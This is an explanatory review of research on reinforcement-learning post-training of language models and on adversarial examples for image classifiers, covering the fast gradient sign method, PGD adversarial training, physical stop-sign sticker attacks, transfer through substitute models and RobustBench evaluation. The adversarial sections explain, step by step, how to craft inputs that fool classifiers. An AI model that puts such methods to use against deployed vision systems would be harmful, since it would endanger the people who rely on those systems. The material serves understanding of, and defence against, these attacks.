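Some changes raised the ceiling. Developers usually generate answers with one program and train the model with another, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Khatri and colleagues reduced this mismatch by using more precise numbers in the model's last layer, and the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Newer loss formulas also raised it. A higher ceiling is hard to compare with a compute efficiency gain such as the 12-fold gain from better pretraining text. If the target score is 0.55, for example, the old method never reaches it, so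 the compute efficiency gain is infinite.

But the improvements overlap. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices in a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time. Most of the resulting versions reached a similar ceiling, and mainly lost speed. For example, returning to an older loss formula lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. The precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in this test, though it still helped a larger one. Khatri and colleagues still advise keeping such components because they make training more stable. Some of the alternatives they tried broke down in runs longer than about 4,000 GPU-hours.

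One change that raised the performance ceiling was to stop training on problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. In pretraining, selecting examples this way would count as data curation.

The ceilings are also extrapolations. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits training runs about as well as the S-shaped curve, because the plateau appears only late in training. In mathematics, forecasts from either formula were reliable up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but they were less reliable in programming and planning. Similarly, in the longest run by Khatri and colleagues, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted the result at 100,000.

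Other work suggests that the choice of algorithm matters less. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites several studies in which simpler methods rivalled policy-gradient training in some settings. One such method keeps only a model's correct answers and trains the model to predict them. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reverses Khatri and colleagues' design by using one reinforcement-learning algorithm throughout and varying the data from which a model learns chess. Datasets of best moves and best sequences of moves were the most effective, especially with small amounts of other material added. Each study varied only the algorithm or only the data, so their results cannot be combined to compare the importance of the two.

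### Training on a single problem

Wang and colleagues' experiment seems at first to show that data hardly matter. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem raised its accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 competition-style problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same result as training on 1,209 problems. Training on a single problem about a sail worked about as well, reaching 74.0% at its best.

The model made 1,024 attempts at that one problem in every training step, or about 1.9 million by the time it reached 74.0% accuracy. It also already had much of the necessary ability before this training. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward and trained the model only to vary its output, accuracy still rose to 63.4% within 20 steps. They attribute much of the improvement, whether from training on one problem or many, to the model learning to put its answers in the required format.

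They also changed the answer key for the sail problem:

| Answer key | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| 12.8, the original key | 74.8% |
| 12.7, the correct answer | 73.4% |
| 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gives | 57.0% |
| A large number that the model never gives | 64.4% |

An answer key that the model can never match produces no rewards, so training gives about the same result as encouraging variety alone. A wrong key that the model can match does more harm because it reinforces bad solutions.

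The effect was much weaker in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which rose from 40.8% to 45.8% after training on the sail problem and only to 43.2% after training on all 1,209 problems. The content of the example matters too. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single problem designed to combine several subjects improved results in physics, chemistry and biology as well as mathematics, and did better than training on larger datasets.

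### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) went further and trained models with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. They reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 percentage points on the same test from correct rewards, 24.1 from rewards for wrong answers and 21.4 from random rewards.

Random rewards should cancel out on average. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far training can change a token's probability in one round. If the limit is 20% in either direction, it can restrict both rises and falls for an unlikely token, but only falls for a token with a probability of 0.9, which cannot rise by 20% without exceeding 1. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does often, and some of Qwen's habits happen to help in mathematics.

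Later studies dispute how much of the gain was real. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) presents evidence that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included test problems. On newly made problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), which used training problems that its authors believe were new to the model, argues instead that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the output is. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that several papers on reinforcement learning, including the one that reported this gain, gave starting scores below those in official releases, so some of the gain may come from testing the original model badly.

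Models also differ in how well they tolerate errors in the answer key. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science when up to 70% of the answers were wrong. Llama deteriorated at 50%, as did Qwen on graph problems. The results with random rewards are therefore better evidence that pretraining had already given Qwen much of what the test measured than that correct answers do not matter in general.

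### What reinforcement learning adds

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The training raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The team then had the original model write solutions, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the original model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. A small number of choices can account for most of the improvement, although each one affects everything the model writes afterwards.

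*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) concludes that short training mostly establishes a useful format, while sustained training can modestly improve reasoning. According to *Select and Improve* (2026), training can teach a model to choose among strategies it learned in pretraining, but improving those strategies requires harder problems than the model saw in earlier supervised training. Better problems would then matter more once a model has exhausted the easy gains.

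These findings make it harder to divide credit between data and algorithms. If reinforcement learning mainly draws out abilities from pretraining, the gain comes from both the pretraining text and the later training. Model size also matters. In Khatri and colleagues' study, a larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

### The missing crossed experiment

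The available estimates of post-training gains do not separate data from algorithms. Epoch AI lists a 5- to 30-fold gain in compute efficiency for most individual post-training innovations and roughly a tenfold gain for early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests. It also lists Anthropic's informal estimate of a threefold gain per year, which Anthropic did not explain.

*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 150 studies and reports, is the closest attempt in 2026 to attribute progress to data or algorithms. Li and colleagues write that recent work often finds data more important than training algorithms. They warn against crediting a gain to the optimiser just because it is the part that developers describe. Two systems trained with the same reinforcement-learning method may use different problems, checkers and environments,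 and worked solutions by different authors. Li and colleagues specify what developers should disclose to make attribution possible, but they do not calculate how much data and algorithms each contributed.

An equivalent of Patel and Han's experiment would be expensive but possible. Khatri and colleagues used 16,000 GPU-hours for each run in their main comparison of methods. Testing seven methods on each of seven collections of problems, with runs of that length, would take 784,000 GPU-hours, almost twice their total compute budget, and would cover only one pretrained model. Testing an old and a new method on both an old and a new collection would take four runs, or 64,000 GPU-hours. Outside researchers would still have to use public problems, because the leading developers keep their expert examples and practice environments private.

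## How small changes to a picture fool an image classifier

By 2017 the best classifiers made fewer errors than a trained person on the ordinary photographs in the ImageNet contest. However, someone who knows a classifier's parameters can make an adversarial example, an altered photograph that looks unchanged to people but that the classifier labels wrongly with high confidence. These attacks work because a classifier adds up a very large number of small effects, and an attacker can make nearly all of them push in the same direction. Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why training produces such sensitive classifiers, but each fits only part of the evidence.

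### The first adversarial examples

One would expect a good classifier to ignore tiny changes, since they do not turn one object into another. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested this by searching for the smallest change r that would make a network give a picture x a chosen wrong label l. Their search minimised

c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

and kept every pixel value between 0 and 1. The first term grows with the size of the change, and the second is large when the network gives label l a low probability. The team adjusted the constant c until they found a small change that produced the wrong label.

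The search worked on every picture and network tested. AlexNet, for example, labelled a series of altered photographs, including one of a school bus, as ostriches. Across 64 examples, the average distortion was 0.0065, or about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Another group, led by Battista Biggio, published similar attacks the same year.

Random changes reduced accuracy far less than changes chosen to fool the network. On MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, chosen changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable to people, yet accuracy was still 51%.

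Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be so rare that a test set would almost never include one, yet still be found near almost every picture. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change. These limits range from 2.75 to 11 across the eight layers and multiply to roughly 790,000. The real magnification may be much lower, but a limit this high cannot rule out large effects from small changes.

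### The panda and the gradient sign method

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy replaced the slow search with a single calculation. In their best-known example, GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a small change to the pixels, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two versions look identical.

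The attack changed each pixel value by 0.007 on the network's input scale, about one brightness step. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that the change was slightly less than a full step, so a standard image file could not store it. The attack therefore altered the network's input numbers, which is easier than altering a picture that a camera must then photograph.

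The method of calculation is the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

- x is the original picture, written as a list of pixel values, and x′ is the altered one.
- y is the correct label.
- θ stands for the network's parameters.
- J is the loss.
- ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, with one entry for each pixel value.
- sign replaces each entry with +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative.
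- ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the most that any pixel value may change.

The attack leaves the trained parameters fixed and changes the picture to raise the loss that training lowered. The limit ε applies to each pixel value separately, so changing every value by the full ε helps, even where the effect is small. The attack therefore uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient, not its size.

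Smaller pictures needed larger changes. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range. People can see a change that large but can still read the digits. A simple classifier misread 99.9% of the altered digits, and a deeper network misread 89.4% with an average confidence of 97.6%.

### Why chosen changes add up

A simplified classifier shows why the direction of the changes matters so much. Many networks take colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, with three values per pixel, or 150,528 values in all. Suppose a classifier multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results to get a score for "panda". Every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each value by one brightness step, or 1/255.

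An attacker who knows the weights lowers each value with a positive weight and raises each value with a negative one. Every change then lowers the score, and the total shift is

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the signs are random, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of values:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

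So the chosen changes are about 388 times as effective as random ones of the same size. If the score is the log-odds of "panda" and the classifier starts 95% confident, the chosen changes reduce its confidence to about 5%, while random changes typically alter it by less than 0.1 percentage points. Random noise could match the attack only by changing each value by about 1.5 times the full brightness range, which is impossible.

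Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks are vulnerable for this reason. Deep networks are not linear overall, but developers build them from nearly linear parts, such as AlexNet's units, because these are easier to train. In a linear classifier that distinguished threes from sevens, the gradient sign method raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. In a deeper network, the scores changed in nearly straight segments as ε increased, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. Adversarial examples thus fill broad regions, which counts against the idea that they lie in tiny pockets.

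If this explanation is right, less linear models should be harder to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern. It still misread 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. However, the researchers could not train deeper versions to be accurate.

Near-linearity only partly explains why small changes fool a classifier. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the gradient sign method causes a top-1 error of around 63% to 69% on ImageNet for ε from 2 to 32. If the classifier's score were linear, it would shift 16 times as far at ε = 32 as at ε = 2, so the error rate should rise much more than it does. The gradient describes a deep network well only close to the original picture, and a single large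 step can overshoot. Stronger attacks therefore take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

The argument also assumes a given set of weights. If someone enlarged the panda picture by replacing each pixel with four identical ones, and gave each copy a quarter of the original pixel's weight, the classifier would produce the same score as before and be no easier to fool, despite having four times as many inputs. A large number of inputs makes an attack possible, but the weights the classifier learns determine how well the attack works.

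### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer a second explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that photographs contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that do help predict the label. Training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier uses these patterns as well as visible features such as ears and tails.

A hypothetical classifier of cats and dogs shows how a pattern can be both useful and fragile. Its measurement of body shape averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, so body shape alone identifies about 84% of animals correctly. Its measurement of a faint texture averages +0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs, with a standard deviation of only 0.004. Texture alone is right more than 99% of the time, so training will favour it. But a change of 0.02 is enough to give a cat the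 texture of a typical dog, while giving it a typical dog's body shape takes a change of 2, which is 100 times as large.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function f that turns a picture x into a number. They label the two classes y = +1 and y = −1, and call a feature useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. A feature is robustly useful if this average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each picture. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

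Their main experiment trained a classifier on labels that look wrong to people. They started with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, and followed these steps:

1. Take a picture, for example of a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
2. Alter the picture very slightly so that an ordinary classifier labels it "cat".
3. Put the altered picture into a new training set with the label "cat".
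4. Train a new classifier on the whole set, and test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

The second classifier did well on normal pictures. If the small changes had been meaningless flaws of the first classifier, the second should have learned nothing useful from them. The team repeated the experiment with a restricted version of ImageNet.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on normal pictures from the restricted ImageNet |
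|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, with random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, with one fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The last row shows the strictest test. If the label of every dog becomes "cat", a classifier that learns from visible shapes will get normal dogs wrong. The second classifier still reached 43.7%, so it must have learned largely from the faint patterns. The random targets are a weaker test because the small changes can also carry traces of visible features. The researcher Gabriel Goh examined this possibility and found that such traces could account for a small amount of the accuracy.

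According to this explanation, part of the cause is in the data, so ordinary training on pictures without the fragile patterns should produce a more resistant classifier. Ilyas and colleagues found that it did when they built such a set of pictures using a classifier that was already resistant.

But not every adversarial example fits this explanation. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new classifier could learn nothing useful, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes may exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. Removing fragile patterns from the training data would not fix these blind spots.

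*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the hidden patterns are. If they were as useful as natural features, a model should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone. High accuracy in the relabelling experiment is weaker evidence of usefulness, because the team took the patterns from one classifier and tested them by training another for the same task.

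### Geometric limits

The third explanation applies to every possible classifier, however it is trained. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) bases it on the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. If one hemisphere of a globe with a radius of 1 is extended by a distance of 0.1, it covers about 55% of the surface. In 1,000 dimensions, the same extension covers at least 99.6%, so almost every point is close to the border between the two halves.

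A picture with n pixel values is a point in an n-dimensional cube, and a classifier divides the cube into regions, one for each label. Shafahi and colleagues prove that if the region for a class fills no more than half the cube, a random picture from that class is either misclassified or within a distance ε of a different label with a probability of at least

1 − U × e^(−2πε²) / (2πε)

Here ε is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. U is the highest density of the class, which equals 1 if the class's pictures are spread evenly over the cube.

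With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.97%. For a picture with 150,528 values, a distance of ε = 1 is the same as changing every value by two thirds of a brightness step. The mistake with the panda would then be unremarkable, because no classifier could avoid such mistakes.

Real pictures, however, are far from evenly spread. If a class were spread evenly over only 90% of the range of each value, U would be about 10^6,888. The formula would then guarantee nothing until the change was equivalent to about 33 brightness steps in every value, which people would easily see. Photographs are far more concentrated still, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. The theorem therefore does not show that the panda attack was unavoidable.

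The guarantee is particularly weak when the limit is on the change to each separate value, as in the gradient sign method. The theorem also requires the classifier to label every point in the cube, so it need not apply to a classifier that can answer "don't know". An attacker could still make such a classifier useless by altering normal pictures so that it answers "don't know".

Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the number of dimensions is not the main cause. Enlarging MNIST digits by repeating pixels does not change the underlying limit if the permitted distance grows in proportion to the picture's width. They also found that classifiers for CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 values, were much easier to fool than classifiers for MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 values. Their theory predicts this difference because photographs vary in more complex ways than digits and so have a lower U.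 This result supports the theory only indirectly, since nobody knows U for real photographs.

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) used samples from real datasets to estimate how much this geometry limits robustness. The results suggest that the geometry is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable, so more robust ones may be possible.

The definition of an adversarial example also affects what the theorems prove. Shafahi and colleagues count any nearby point with a different label, even if the change has turned the object into something else. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) contrasts this with proofs that count only altered pictures that the classifier gets wrong. Those proofs assume that the classifier already makes some errors and show that, in a sufficiently concentrated space, most pictures lie close to a misclassified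 one.

### Transfer between models

An adversarial example made for one classifier often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues split MNIST's 60,000 training digits into two halves and made adversarial examples for a network trained on the first half. They then tested these examples on a network of a different design trained on the same half, and on a network of the same design trained on the second half.

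| Digits shown | Error of the network with a different design | Error of the network with different training digits |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest changes that fooled the first network (standard deviation about 0.06) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of similar size | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| The same changes, enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes transferred poorly to the network trained on different digits, but enlarging them modestly made them far more effective. The linear example suggests why. Suppose an attacker does not know the target's weights and copies the signs from another model. If 75% of the signs are right, the correct changes outnumber the wrong ones by half of the total, so the score shifts by half of 5.9, or about 2.95. This reduces the classifier's confidence from 95% to about 50%. Even with 51% of the signs right, the shift is about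 eight times the typical effect of random noise.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain transfer by arguing that models trained for the same task will probably have similar weights. They found that when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an altered digit, the two gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the deep network and a radial basis function network.

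Ilyas and colleagues argue that the similarity comes from the data, because different networks learn the same fragile patterns from it. They trained five network designs on relabelled pictures made by attacking a ResNet-50. Adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 most often fooled normally trained networks of the designs that had learned most from these pictures. The two accounts are compatible, since learning similar patterns may produce similar weights. The geometric theorems do not predict transfer, because they can guarantee that each classifier has a weak point near a picture but not that two classifiers share it.

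Adversarial examples made for one model often fool others, so keeping a model's parameters secret does not fully protect it. An attacker can train a substitute model, create examples that fool it, and try them on the target. Combining several models helps little if they are alike. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the answers of twelve networks, and the combination still misclassified 87.9% of adversarial examples aimed at just one of them.

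### Altered road signs

Attacks on physical objects are harder because the lighting and the camera's distance and angle keep changing. A change of less than one brightness step would also disappear in the camera's noise. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, therefore used changes that people can see but are likely to mistake for graffiti.

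The researchers assumed an attacker who knows the classifier completely and can put stickers on a road sign, but cannot touch the car or the sign's surroundings. The attacker wants the classifier to read a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45". They collected photographs of stop signs from different distances and angles, and added versions with altered brightness and cropping. They then searched for one pattern that raised the probability of the wrong label in all of these pictures. A mask confined the pattern to a few patches on the sign, and an extra term in the formula favoured colours a printer could reproduce.

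The final pattern was a set of black and white stickers on a real stop sign. In photographs from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees, the classifier labeled the sign "Speed Limit 45" every time. The team also filmed the sign from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour and checked every tenth frame. The classifier gave the wrong label the team had chosen in 84.8% of the checked frames. A similar attack on a second classifier succeeded in 80% of the positions and 87.5% of the frames.

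These results do not show that stickers would make a commercial car drive through a stop sign. The team had built both classifiers, and the first recognised only 17 kinds of sign, with an accuracy of 91%. Some of its wrong answers also won by a narrow margin. For example, from 5 feet away and 45 degrees to the side, it gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 37% and "Stop" 31%. The researchers also cropped each picture to the sign by hand. When they varied the crop at random, the attack's success rate fell to 70% for the first classifier and 60% for the second.

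A car must also find the sign in a whole scene, which requires an object detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) disputed the practical danger for this reason, and *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that the altered signs did not fool the leading detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their attack did fool a detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* also describes a different attack, which puts a sticker with small dots on the camera and leaves the sign unaltered. The experiments show that adversarial examples can survive printing and changes of viewpoint, but the risk on the road depends on the rest of the driving system.

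### Whether people are fooled too

One objection is that people also misjudge pictures, as optical illusions show, so adversarial examples may not be a weakness specific to machines. Elsayed and colleagues tested whether attacks designed for image classifiers also affect people. They made pictures that fooled ten networks at once, because such attacks are more likely to work on other systems, and added a layer to the networks that imitated the blurring of peripheral vision. Each pixel could change by up to 32 brightness steps, which is visible and more than 30 times the change to the panda.

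The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by patterns of random black and white squares that interrupted further visual processing. They then chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, the team turned some perturbations upside down before adding them. This kept their strength the same but broke their alignment with the picture.

| Pictures | People tested | Less accurate than with clean pictures | Less accurate than with upside-down perturbations |
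|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The last column suggests that the perturbations did more than make the pictures less clear. In another test, neither answer was correct. For example, participants had to choose "cat" or "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane that the team had altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog. In all three groups of pictures, participants chose the target significantly more than half the time. When the team divided the answers by response time, the effect was significant for the quicker answers but not for the slower ones.

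The objection is therefore partly right. People and networks seem to respond to some of the same patterns that attackers use, so adversarial examples are probably not all meaningless quirks of a single model. But the effect on people needed much larger changes and very brief viewing. With unlimited time, people generally recognised the original object.

Elsayed and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The brain has many feedback connections that the tested networks lack, and these may correct a mistaken first impression if they have enough time. Or people may be just as vulnerable to other changes, which nobody knows how to find because we can't calculate the gradient of a brain. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem would apply to a person sorting pictures just as it does to a network, so if the first explanation is right, geometry does not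 make such errors on photographs unavoidable for every observer.

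## Whether data, compute or training methods make classifiers robust

An image classifier can fail because the images it is given differ from those it was trained on, or because an attacker has altered them. Failures of the first kind tend to be less common with larger models and, to a lesser extent, larger datasets. Resistance to attackers has come mainly from adversarial training, in which a model learns from images that are altered during training to fool it. More data and compute improve the results of adversarial training, but a classifier trained in the standard way usually has almost no resistance to a strong attack, however accurate it is.

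### Natural shifts and chosen perturbations

A natural shift is a change in the pictures that nobody aims at a particular classifier, such as a new camera, bad weather, or drawings in place of photographs. Researchers measure robustness to such a shift by counting how many shifted pictures the classifier labels correctly. For chosen perturbations, they use a worst-case measure called robust accuracy, which is the share of pictures the classifier still labels correctly after the most harmful change that an attack can find within the perturbation budget.

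The two measures can rank the same classifiers in nearly opposite orders. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, who run the public leaderboard *RobustBench*, tested four CIFAR-10 classifiers on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The last column gives the leaderboard's figures for the same classifiers under attack.

| Training | Accuracy in fog | Robust accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
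| Ordinary | 74.4% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, 50-layer network | 38.8% | 49.25% |
| Adversarial, 34-layer network | 22.0% | 53.42% |
| Adversarial, 28-layer network with extra pictures | 31.1% | 59.53% |

Adversarial training does help on average across all the corruptions in the same test collection, and fog is an unfavourable case for it. But anyone who chose a classifier for its score under attack would have got poor performance in fog, while choosing by the fog score would have given no protection against attack.

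In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a related asymmetry between chosen and random changes. They trained 229 models on seven datasets and measured both accuracy under attack and the probability that a label stays correct under a small random perturbation. Adversarial training improved both. Methods designed for random perturbations preserved more ordinary accuracy but gave less resistance to attacks. This fits the linear classifier described earlier, in which random changes mostly cancel and chosen ones add up.

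### Thirty-six models under black-box tests

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 published models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They changed colours and brightness at random, laid geometric patterns over the pictures, and used existing collections of corrupted photographs and artistic renderings. These are black-box tests, which use no gradients and require no knowledge of the model's parameters. The changes could be large, as long as people would still recognise the object. The results are therefore better evidence about natural shifts than about worst-case perturbations.

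The team measured the attack success rate, the percentage of correctly labelled pictures that a model gets wrong after the change. They fitted it to the number of training images and, separately, to the number of parameters:

rate = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(images)

rate = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(parameters)

Ten times as many images thus went with a rate 3.2 points lower, and ten times as many parameters with a rate 13.4 points lower. However, the larger models usually had larger datasets as well (the correlation was 0.59), so each formula credits its own input with some of the other's effect. Fitting both together gives

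rate = 137.67 − 0.46 × log₁₀(images) − 12.53 × log₁₀(parameters)

In the joint formula, going from 1.2 million images to 22 billion lowers the success rate by only about 2 points, compared with 13 points in the formula that uses images alone.

Data still matter, but the formula counts images without regard to their quality, which was also a weakness of Erdil and Besiroglu's model of progress in image recognition. The largest version of DINOv2, which learned from 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest success rate, 10.3%. Two other models did slightly worse despite learning from about 155 times as many images. Among CLIP-type models, which learn from pictures and their captions, those with the same architecture almost always did better with more images. The 36 models also differ in architecture and training method, so a formula with two inputs cannot separate all the causes.

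Scale seems to protect classifiers much less when an attacker chooses the perturbation. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on 200 pictures that other researchers had altered to fool a different group of models. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B labelled 63.5% of the clean pictures correctly but only 27.0% of the altered ones. Qwen-2.5-VL-72B fell from 57.0% to 13.0%. An attack aimed directly at these models would probably lower their accuracy further.

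### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst permitted version of each picture:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], where no entry of δ exceeds ε in size

Here δ is the perturbation, L is the loss and f_θ is the classifier with weights θ. The other symbols mean the same as in the fast gradient sign method. Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with an attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used these settings for CIFAR-10:

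1. Add a random perturbation to each picture in a batch, with no pixel value changing by more than ε = 8/255, or eight brightness steps.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, and move every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Cut back any change that now exceeds ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken ten steps.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, and go on to the next batch.

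The attack in steps 1 to 4 is called projected gradient descent (PGD). It must restart for every batch, because a perturbation that worked against the old weights may not work against the new ones. With ten attack steps, each training step takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Bartoldson and colleagues also included the clean pictures in the loss, which lets a developer trade robust accuracy against ordinary accuracy.

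The earlier example of cats and dogs shows why there is a trade-off between robust and ordinary accuracy. If an attacker can shift each measurement by 0.02, the accuracy of classifying by the faint texture falls from more than 99% to less than 1%, while that of classifying by body shape falls only from 84.1% to 83.6%. The weights that minimise the worst-case loss therefore ignore the texture. This raises robust accuracy from less than 1% to almost 84%, but lowers ordinary accuracy from 99% to 84%.

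The protection may also be narrower than a developer hopes. Zimmerli and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on pictures overlaid with geometric patterns. The networks became robust to patterns of other shapes, sizes and angles, but not to patterns in new colours.

### Why robust learning can need more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that even in a simple statistical model, learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. The gap comes from the information in the examples, so no training algorithm or type of classifier can remove it. Experiments in the paper found a similar gap on standard image collections.

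Suppose a program takes 10,000 measurements of each picture. Each measurement averages +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and which class is positive varies from measurement to measurement. The program learns the signs from labelled examples, then uses them to add up the measurements. Ten examples are enough to get about 62% of the signs right. The total then averages 248 in favour of the correct class, with a standard deviation of 100, so the program labels about 99% of new pictures correctly.

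An attacker allowed to shift every measurement by 0.05, a twentieth of its random variation, can subtract 500 from that total, which reduces accuracy to below 1%. To reach a robust accuracy of 99%, the program must get about 87% of the signs right, which takes around 125 examples, twelve times as many. A rough idea of each measurement is enough for ordinary accuracy because the errors cancel, but the program can tolerate much less error under attack.

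Labelled pictures are expensive, so researchers asked whether the additional examples need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, divided the expected robust error into two parts. One depends on how often the classifier is wrong on ordinary pictures. The other depends on how often a perturbation changes its answer, and a developer can reduce that part using unlabelled pictures.

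Experiments the same year supported this. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that on CIFAR-10, adding unlabelled pictures to 4,000 labelled ones raised robust accuracy by 21.7%, more than 95% of the improvement from adding the same number of labelled pictures. Pictures from the unverified TinyImages collection also helped. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon and colleagues (2019) reached 59.53% on the RobustBench test, compared with 53.08% for the best 2019 method without extra data, which used a somewhat deeper network.

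### How RobustBench measures resistance

Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used in the test, and a weak attack overstates it. Croce and colleagues demonstrate this on 50 images with the classifier from Carmon and colleagues. Its accuracy was 58% under a basic PGD attack, 54% under a stronger one, and 52% after adding a third attack. Any published figure is therefore an upper limit that a better attack may lower.

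RobustBench applies the same set of four attacks, AutoAttack, to every entry. The *RobustBench* paper reports that, in a large study, AutoAttack improved on the original papers' evaluations in almost every case. In the late-2020 edition of the leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, four published defences, including some from leading conferences, had robust accuracies between 0.00% and 1.35%.

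Entries must also have gradients that are generally nonzero, give answers that involve no randomness, and run no search while classifying. Defences that break these rules often only hide the gradient, which leaves attacks that follow it without a useful direction even though the adversarial examples still exist. Croce and colleagues also accept results from attacks designed for one particular defence, and aim to list the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

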